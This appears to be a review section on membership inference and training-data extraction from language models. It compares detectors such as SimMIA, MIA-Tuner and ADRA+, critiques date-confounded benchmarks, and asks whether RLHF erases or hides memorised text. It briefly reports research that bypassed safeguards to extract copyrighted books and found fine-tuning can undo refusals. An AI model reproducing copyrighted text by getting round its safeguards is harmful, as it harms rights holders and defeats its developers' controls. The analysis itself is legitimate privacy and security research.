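Estimating the probability of an unlikely word takes many samples, but Yi and Li drew only ten per position from the commercial models to limit the cost. A word with a probability of 1% will be absent from ten samples about nine times in ten, and its count will then be zero, just as it would almost always be for a word with a probability of one in a million. Their method, SimMIA, therefore gives partial credit to sampled words that are similar in meaning to the actual word. It also repeats the test with seven known non-members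 placed before the passage, because this tends to disrupt a model's predictions more for members.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, turn the samples into an estimate of the log-likelihood. They make three estimates for each passage: one with nothing before it ($\widehat{LL}_0$), one after a set of non-members ($\widehat{LL}_{\text{non}}$) and one after a set of members ($\widehat{LL}_{\text{mem}}$). The score is

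$$S(x)=\frac{\widehat{LL}_{\text{non}}(x)-\widehat{LL}_{\text{mem}}(x)}{\widehat{LL}_0(x)}$$

If the estimates were −3.4 when the passage follows non-members, −2.9 when it follows members and −3.0 when nothing precedes it, the score would be 0.17. Higher scores suggest membership.

Both groups used WikiMIA-25, which Yi and Li built from Wikipedia articles about events in 2015 and 2016 (members) and between March and September 2025 (non-members). These are the AUCs for three commercial models, including the results when Niu and colleagues ran SimMIA themselves:

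| Model | SimMIA, Yi and Li | SimMIA, Niu and colleagues | New method, Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.910 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.782 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867 | 0.605 | 0.663 |

The two runs of SimMIA gave very different results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the easiest of the three models to test in one paper and the hardest in the other. With roughly 115 texts in each group, the standard error is about 0.04 at most, so the choice of texts alone is unlikely to explain the 0.26 gap between the runs. Within one paper, Yi and Li report AUCs of 0.757 and 0.820 for GPT-5-Chat in two experiments with the same text-only method. Until someone resolves these differences, the figures don't support ranking companies by how much their models reveal.

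Another concern is that the high AUCs may reflect the age of the passages rather than membership. In an experiment on Pythia-6.9B with 32-word passages, the estimated likelihood alone had an AUC of 0.588 on the original WikiMIA. Adding the two sets of preceding texts raised it to 0.848. When Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven texts in each set, the AUC fell to 0.487, and when they used code from GitHub, it was 0.565. They take this to mean that the method needs a genuine contrast between suitable members and non-members. But these test sets also split texts by date, so the preceding texts may help the score separate old passages from new ones.

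### Do newer models reveal less?

Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, are more robust to membership inference, and they see a trend towards "improved privacy protections". Their results support this conclusion on one test set but contradict it on another. The table gives the AUC of the coverage score.

| Model | WikiMIA-24 | WikiMIA-2024 Hard |
|---|---|---|
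| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions | 0.67 and 0.68 | 0.59 and 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Because WikiMIA-24 splits texts by date, the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo could reflect better general knowledge of events before 2017, stronger memorisation or both.

Hallinan and colleagues built the Hard version to reduce this problem. For each Wikipedia article, the member is the summary as it stood at the end of 2016, and the non-member is a version of the same summary edited in 2024 or later. The topics match, but the comparison is unfair to newer models in a different way. A summary edited in 2024 may contain sentences added in 2019 or 2022. GPT-4o's training data runs to late 2023, so it may include many of those sentences, while GPT-3.5's stops in August 2021. GPT-4o may therefore have trained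 on more of the supposed non-member text, which would lower its AUC even if it had memorized the 2016 versions perfectly.

The drop is also small. GPT-4o's AUC is 0.03 or 0.04 below those of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, and the standard error of a single AUC would be about 0.026 on a set of 500 texts.

Even a large and reliable drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o would not show that alignment caused it. OpenAI may also have changed the model's size, training corpus, deduplication and output filters. With duplicates removed, the model trains on a text fewer times, and an output filter can block a passage without changing the model's probabilities. To isolate the effect of RLHF, an outsider would need the version of GPT-4o from just before RLHF, which OpenAI has not released.

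Open models allow a closer comparison, and Hallinan and colleagues include one in an appendix. For OLMo 7B, the AUC of the coverage score was 0.54 for the base model and 0.52 for both the SFT and final Instruct versions. The AUC of the loss score was 0.47 for all three. The 0.02 drop in the coverage score's AUC is not much larger than the standard error of 0.014, and the base model showed so little signal that post-training could hardly reduce it.

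### Training text that chat models still reproduce

A model that seldom repeats its training data may still have memorised a great deal of it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that under ordinary prompting, the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model. When they made it depart from its usual chat behaviour, it produced training text 150 times as often. They recovered more than ten thousand training examples with about $200 of queries.

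Nasr and colleagues suggest that RLHF had made the model appear not to leak training data by teaching it to act as a chat assistant. This fits the jump in extraction once the model stopped behaving like one, but they could not compare the same model before and after RLHF. They also did not measure whether RLHF had narrowed the likelihood gap between members and non-members. They did establish that ordinary chat output can greatly understate how much training text a model retains.

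More recent commercial models can reproduce much longer passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four systems in August and September 2025. They counted only long stretches of nearly verbatim text. These are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered in one run on each system:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
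|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

This book was an extreme case. The researchers mostly chose titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily, and most of their experiments still recovered no more than 10% of a book. They used different settings for each system and make no claim about which company's model carries the greater risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects where it stopped, not how much of the book it had memorised.

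Long verbatim output is much stronger evidence of training than a likelihood score. To choose a safe minimum length for a match, Nasr and colleagues compared large training datasets with news articles written after the datasets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they required a match of at least 50. According to Hallinan and colleagues, Zhang, Das and their co-authors reject ordinary membership tests as proof but argue that evidence from verbatim reproduction can have a controlled false positive rate. Verbatim output does not identify which copy of a text the developer used, and failing to extract a text is not evidence that the model never trained on it.

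Refusals make such failures common. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all trained with RLHF, decline direct requests for long verbatim excerpts from copyrighted books, although fine-tuning can make them reproduce memorised text. Outsiders will soon find parts of this work hard to repeat, because OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027 and will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on its standard interface eight days later.

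## Whether the trace is erased or only hidden from the output

A likelihood score can work less well on a chat model than on its base model. Post-training may have erased the trace of the training data from the weights, or it may have changed the output so that the trace no longer shows there. If the trace is only hidden, a copyright owner could still find it with a better test. Several experiments have found more signs of training data than plain likelihood shows, which makes complete erasure unlikely. However, most of them compared old texts with new ones, and none looked inside a model before and after RLHF.

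### What each hypothesis predicts

If post-training erases the trace, no method can recover it, even with full access to the weights. If it only changes the output, further training or measuring the model's internal activity may still reveal the trace. One success on a fair test would rule out complete erasure, but a failure would prove much less because the method may be weak.

The method's results on the base model matter too. If it already beats likelihood there, then likelihood never showed the whole trace, and post-training cannot take all the blame for hiding it. A flawed test set can also imitate a hidden trace, as these invented AUCs illustrate:

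| | Likelihood score, base → chat | Recovery method, base → chat | Recovery method on matched texts, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training erased the trace | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Post-training hid the trace | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The recovery method relies on dates | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.50 |

Only matched texts distinguish a hidden trace from a method that has learned to tell old articles from new ones.

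If post-training doesn't use a text, the chat model's weights can depend on that text only through the base model's weights. Information theory then implies that post-training can lose information about whether the text was in the pretraining data, or make that information easier or harder to extract, but cannot add any. Zhang and Mireshghallah found that models revealed more email addresses after GRPO on unrelated facts. Since the models had not become better at guessing, the extra addresses must already have been in the weights. So at least some memorised text can be present in a post-trained model without showing in its ordinary output.

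### A detector tuned on labelled examples

The most striking evidence for a hidden trace comes from MIA-Tuner, a detector built by Fu and colleagues. For chat models, they put a soft prompt, which is a set of trainable vectors that act like extra words, before a question asking whether a text was in the training data. They tuned these vectors on 80 texts that were in the training data and 80 that were not, so that the model would answer "Yes" for the first group and "No" for the second. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Base models are poor at answering questions, so for them they tuned the soft prompt to widen the difference in loss between the two groups instead.

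On WikiMIA-24, the detector had an average AUC of 0.971 on chat models, compared with 0.633 for the best existing score. On base models, the averages were 0.980 and 0.775. The detector's highest AUC was 0.998, on Gemma's chat model, where perplexity had fallen almost to chance. Fu and colleagues conclude that their method "reactivates the faded memorization signals".

A detector that had learned to recognise dates would produce the same results. The tuning data was split by date in the same way as the test set, so the model could learn to answer "Yes" to old events and "No" to recent ones. The sample text in Fu and colleagues' prompt templates is about the 2016 Boston Marathon, and anyone who knew how they had built the test set could label that text correctly without access to the model. Post-training would hardly affect the ability to recognise dates, so the AUC would be high for both base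 and chat models.

Blind baselines, which don't query the model, can easily exploit the dates. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership tests, reports that the most useful words for separating members from non-members in the original WikiMIA are mostly years. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports that a simple rule, which checks whether the latest date in a passage falls before 2023, identified 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published attack that queried a model identified 43.2% of members.

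A blind classifier based on word counts did better than Fu and colleagues' MIA-Tuner on the original WikiMIA. The classifier had an AUC of 0.970 in *Leak It* (2026), while MIA-Tuner averaged 0.894 on chat models and 0.899 on base models. The comparison is rough because the classifier used full documents and MIA-Tuner used 128-token passages. There seems to be no comparable blind result for WikiMIA-24, but Hallinan and colleagues expect WikiMIA-24 to have the same flaw because Fu and colleagues changed the cutoff date and kept the collection method.

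The detector nearly fails when dates no longer help it tell which texts were in the training data. Shi and colleagues tuned it on the matched texts of OLMo-Detect, and its average AUC on the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models was 0.55. The average fell to 0.49 when they tuned the detector on eight collections and tested it on the ninth. Zlib, which needs no labelled examples, reached 0.68 on the same benchmark.

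Small tuning sets may explain part of this failure. Shi and colleagues set aside about a tenth of each collection for tuning, which gave the detector only about 15 member and 15 non-member web pages. But it had about 100 members and 100 non-members from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Fu and colleagues had needed only 30 of each to exceed an AUC of 0.95. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the detector averaged 0.53 on the two mid-training collections, one of which was GSM8K, while perplexity averaged 0.80. If tuning had restored weakened traces of the training data, the detector should not have missed a signal that perplexity could still pick up.

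MIA-Tuner's high AUCs are therefore weak evidence that chat models keep a hidden trace. Its failure on OLMo-Detect isn't evidence that the trace was erased, because simpler scores detected one in the same models.

### Rewarding the model for reconstructing a text

Reinforcement learning can also serve as a detection method. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, introduced an attack called ADRA, which trains a copy of the model to reconstruct the texts under test. The idea is that a model should learn to reconstruct a text more easily if it has trained on that text before. Unlike MIA-Tuner, ADRA needs no labelled examples. It has four steps:

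1. Give the model the first part of each text and have it write many continuations.
2. Compare each continuation with the true ending and with seven endings from other texts.
3. Use the highest similarity as the reward, and train the model with GRPO.
4. Sample new continuations and score the text by how closely they match its true ending.

The seven other endings are meant to limit how much the model learns about the texts during this training. If the reward depended only on the true ending, training could teach the model texts it had never seen, making members and non-members harder to tell apart. Ordinary SFT on the texts has this problem. In a test on AIME problems, Yin and colleagues found that detection got worse as SFT continued and better as reinforcement learning continued.

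A variant called ADRA+ starts with an estimate $p$ of how likely the text is to be a member, based on a score such as Min-K%++. The reward is

$$r=p\,c_{\text{all}}+(1-p)\,c_{\text{other}}$$

where $c_{\text{all}}$ is the highest similarity to any of the eight endings and $c_{\text{other}}$ is the highest similarity to the seven false ones. Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.30 to the true ending and at most 0.20 to the others. The reward is 0.28 if $p$ is 0.8, but only 0.22 if $p$ is 0.2, so the model has more reason to reconstruct texts that already look like members.

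These are some of the AUCs, with the way each test set separates members from non-members:

| Model and texts | Members / non-members | Loss | Min-K%++ | ADRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, books | Older books / books from 2023 on | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2-7B, WikiMIA-2024 Hard | Old / new versions of articles | 0.457 | 0.506 | 0.606 |
| Olmo3-7B-Instruct, arXiv papers | Up to April 2023 / after 2025 began | 0.711 | 0.374 | 0.924 |
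| Tulu2-7B, Olympia Math | Random split | 0.537 | 0.602 | 0.705 |
| Tulu3-8B, WildChat | Included in / left out of the SFT data | 0.518 | 0.643 | 0.656 |

ADRA+ had only modest success on WikiMIA-2024 Hard, but the result is interesting because the likelihood scores were not useful there. However, as in the tests on GPT-4o, the newer versions of the articles may contain sentences that the model trained on. ADRA+ still had an AUC of 0.566 after Yin and colleagues paraphrased the texts, so some of its success may come from the content of the older versions rather than their exact wording.

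The 0.606 comes from Qwen2-7B, a base model, so it also isn't evidence that post-training hid anything. Olmo3-7B-Instruct, the only post-trained model in the pretraining tests, has a much higher score of 0.924, but at least 20 months separate its members from its non-members. On the book data, a blind classifier by Das and colleagues had an AUC of 0.914, well above ADRA+'s.

Olympia Math, a set of competition problems, avoids these date differences because Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Tulu2-7B on a random part of it. ADRA+ detected the problems used in training much better than plain loss, but subtracting the loss of the base model, Llama2-7B, worked equally well, with an AUC of 0.703. The trace was therefore already in the output, but differences in how predictable the problems were had obscured it.

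The same comparison had an AUC of 0.662 on the WildChat conversations, slightly above ADRA+'s. Tulu3-8B normally refers to the final Tülu 3 model, which went through DPO and RLVR after SFT. If Yin and colleagues used that version, some trace of the SFT data probably survived both stages. But they did not test the model from before those stages, and the developers' choice of conversations may have made members differ from non-members.

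### Decodable and used information

Dai and colleagues looked inside models to separate what they contain from what they express. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The last step, the readout, turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. At each layer, Dai and colleagues measured how much the hidden state reveals about the actual next token in two ways:

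- **Decodable information** is how much better a separately trained linear probe predicts the token than a baseline that knows only how common each token is.
- **Used information** is how much better the model's own readout does than that baseline when they apply it directly to the same hidden state.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline gives the word "Oban" in "The ferry left Oban at dawn" a probability of 0.001, the probe gives it 0.05 and the readout gives it 0.01. The decodable information is $\log(0.05/0.001)=3.91$, and the used information is $\log(0.01/0.001)=2.30$. If post-training lowered the readout's probability to 0.002 without affecting the probe, used information would drop to 0.69 and decodable information would stay at 3.91. The word would be much less likely in the output, but the probe could still recover the information needed to predict it.

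Both quantities concern the next token rather than membership, so to study membership, Dai and colleagues measured how much each changed during training and subtracted the average change for non-members from the average change for members.

They applied this to Tulu2-7B, using AIME problems and Olympia Math. SFT increased both decodable and used information more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with more passes over the data. ADRA and ADRA+ mostly reduced used information, but by less for members. With ADRA+, this left a difference of 0.18 on AIME and 0.20 on Olympia Math at the final layer, with no comparable difference in decodable information. The attack therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model expresses information it already contains.

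Copying hidden states between the original and trained models, one layer at a time, showed where this difference arises. On Olympia Math, it emerged between layers 8 and 20. The AIME results were less clear, and a small increase in decodable information at layer 8 suggests that some of the effect on AIME may involve what the model stores.

The effects of reinforcement learning were weaker for Wikipedia text from pretraining. Dai and colleagues suggest that a pretraining trace is harder to amplify with later training. They also note that the Min-K%++ estimate used by ADRA+ was no better than chance on those texts.

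### Probes for membership

Dai and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict membership itself from the hidden states. For Qwen2-7B on WikiMIA-2024 Hard, the probe's AUC peaked at 0.78 around layer 20. Together with Yin and colleagues' results for the same model and benchmark, this looks like strong evidence that a model's output understates what it contains:

| Method | What it examines | AUC |
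|---|---|---|
| Loss | Token probabilities | 0.457 |
| Min-K%++ | Token probabilities | 0.506 |
| ADRA+ | Output after further training | 0.606 |
| Linear probe, best layer | Hidden states, with labelled examples | 0.78 |

The 0.78 is well above a blind baseline built from word frequencies and simple text statistics, though Dai and colleagues give the baseline's value only in a plot. Beating this baseline does not prove that the probe detects a trace of training, because Qwen2-7B's hidden states capture far more about a text than word counts do. They may encode that a passage describes the world of 2024, even if no single word shows it. A useful control would be a newer model trained on both versions of each article. If a probe on that model could still separate the versions, it would probably be detecting their age.

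The probes were much worse at distinguishing training texts from other texts in the instruction-tuned Tülu 3. Their AUC peaked at 0.553 for Aya, a multilingual set of instructions and responses, and at 0.605 for WildChat. Dai and colleagues again plot the blind baselines without giving numbers. Both datasets are from post-training, so the results do not show whether a trace of pretraining data survives.

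Probes can also miss a trace that exists. After Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Tulu2-7B on a random half of a set of Olympia Math problems, the loss score had an AUC of 0.61. The membership probe's AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, no better than before the fine-tuning. A failed probe on a chat model would therefore be weak evidence that the trace was erased.

### When behaviour changes but likelihood does not

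Dai and colleagues' GRPO experiment on Qwen2-7B comes closer to showing that reinforcement learning can lower a text's likelihood without removing information about it. The loss on the reference solutions rose, and used information at the final layer fell by 0.53, but decodable information fell by at most 0.026 at the layers they list from 8 to 24. The model still contained most of what a probe needed to predict the solutions, though it was less likely to write them.

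The experiment shows how reinforcement learning could hide a membership trace, but the solutions had no detectable trace to hide.

Training on the questions did leave a mark on the model's behaviour. Dai and colleagues had the model answer each question 32 times and measured its accuracy:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Member questions | 14.1% | 17.0% |
| Held-out questions | 13.2% | 8.8% |
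| Difference | 0.9 points | 8.2 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the final difference runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so its size is very uncertain. Worse answers to held-out questions widened the difference more than better answers to member questions did. Still, the loss score stayed at chance, so a likelihood test would have missed the evidence in the answers. Likelihood had never shown this new trace, so neither hypothesis about a lost trace, that it was erased or that it was hidden, applies.

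### Traces of pretraining in fine-tuned classifiers

*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pretraining membership remains detectable after a model learns a new task. The study used two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-34 and Wide ResNet-101, and a language model, Transformer-XL, fine-tuned to classify texts by topic. None of these was a chat model or went through RLHF.

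Their attack uses the probabilities that the fine-tuned model gives to all of its new categories. In one example, they pretrained image models with and without a picture of a dugong, then fine-tuned them on categories that did not include dugongs. When tested on the picture, the models pretrained on it gave higher probabilities to "elephant" and "platypus" than the other models did, but almost the same probability to "scissors". For the image experiments, the attacker pretrained and fine-tuned 128 comparison models and used their predictions to train a classifier that recognises such differences.

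| Pretraining data → new task | Part of the model updated | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images → CIFAR-10 | Final layer only | 0.684 |
| CIFAR-100 images → CIFAR-10 | About 90% of parameters | 0.624 |
| CIFAR-100 images → pet breeds | All layers | 0.552 |
| Wikipedia text → DBpedia topics | Last third of parameters | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia text → Yahoo Answers topics | Last third of parameters | 0.59 |

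Before fine-tuning, an attack on the CIFAR-100 models had an AUC of 0.832. The trace became harder to detect when fine-tuning changed more of the model, and the weakest result came from the least similar task. The text experiment used the official training, validation and test sets of WikiText-103, so it did not depend on a cutoff date.

These results show that fine-tuning does not necessarily erase every trace of pretraining. They do not show how much of the decline came from erasure, because a fine-tuned classifier's output reveals only part of what its weights contain. Freezing most of a network also guarantees that information in the frozen part survives, whereas RLHF can update the whole model. The image models made 100 or 200 passes over their pretraining data, far more than a large language model makes over most documents.

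### How much of this applies to RLHF

The best evidence against erasure in a chat model comes from Banaei and colleagues' experiment with twin OLMo 2 models, which used ordinary likelihoods rather than a special detector. Most of the likelihood effect survived post-training, and the trace became harder to detect mainly because the scores were more scattered. This fits hiding much better than erasure, but the preference training used DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

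For RLHF with a reward model, the evidence is less direct. The text that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT shows that much of what it had memorised was still there, but this evidence covers only text it had memorised well enough to repeat. In Pappu and colleagues' code experiment, the model stopped reproducing more than half of the memorised examples word for word, and no one seems to have looked inside it to find out whether it had lost them.

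The evidence therefore favors hiding as the explanation for much of the lost signal, but some of the trace has likely faded too, and the proportions under RLHF are unknown. Measuring them would require running PPO with a learned reward model on twins like those of Banaei and colleagues, then comparing likelihoods and decodable information for the same matched documents before and after PPO.
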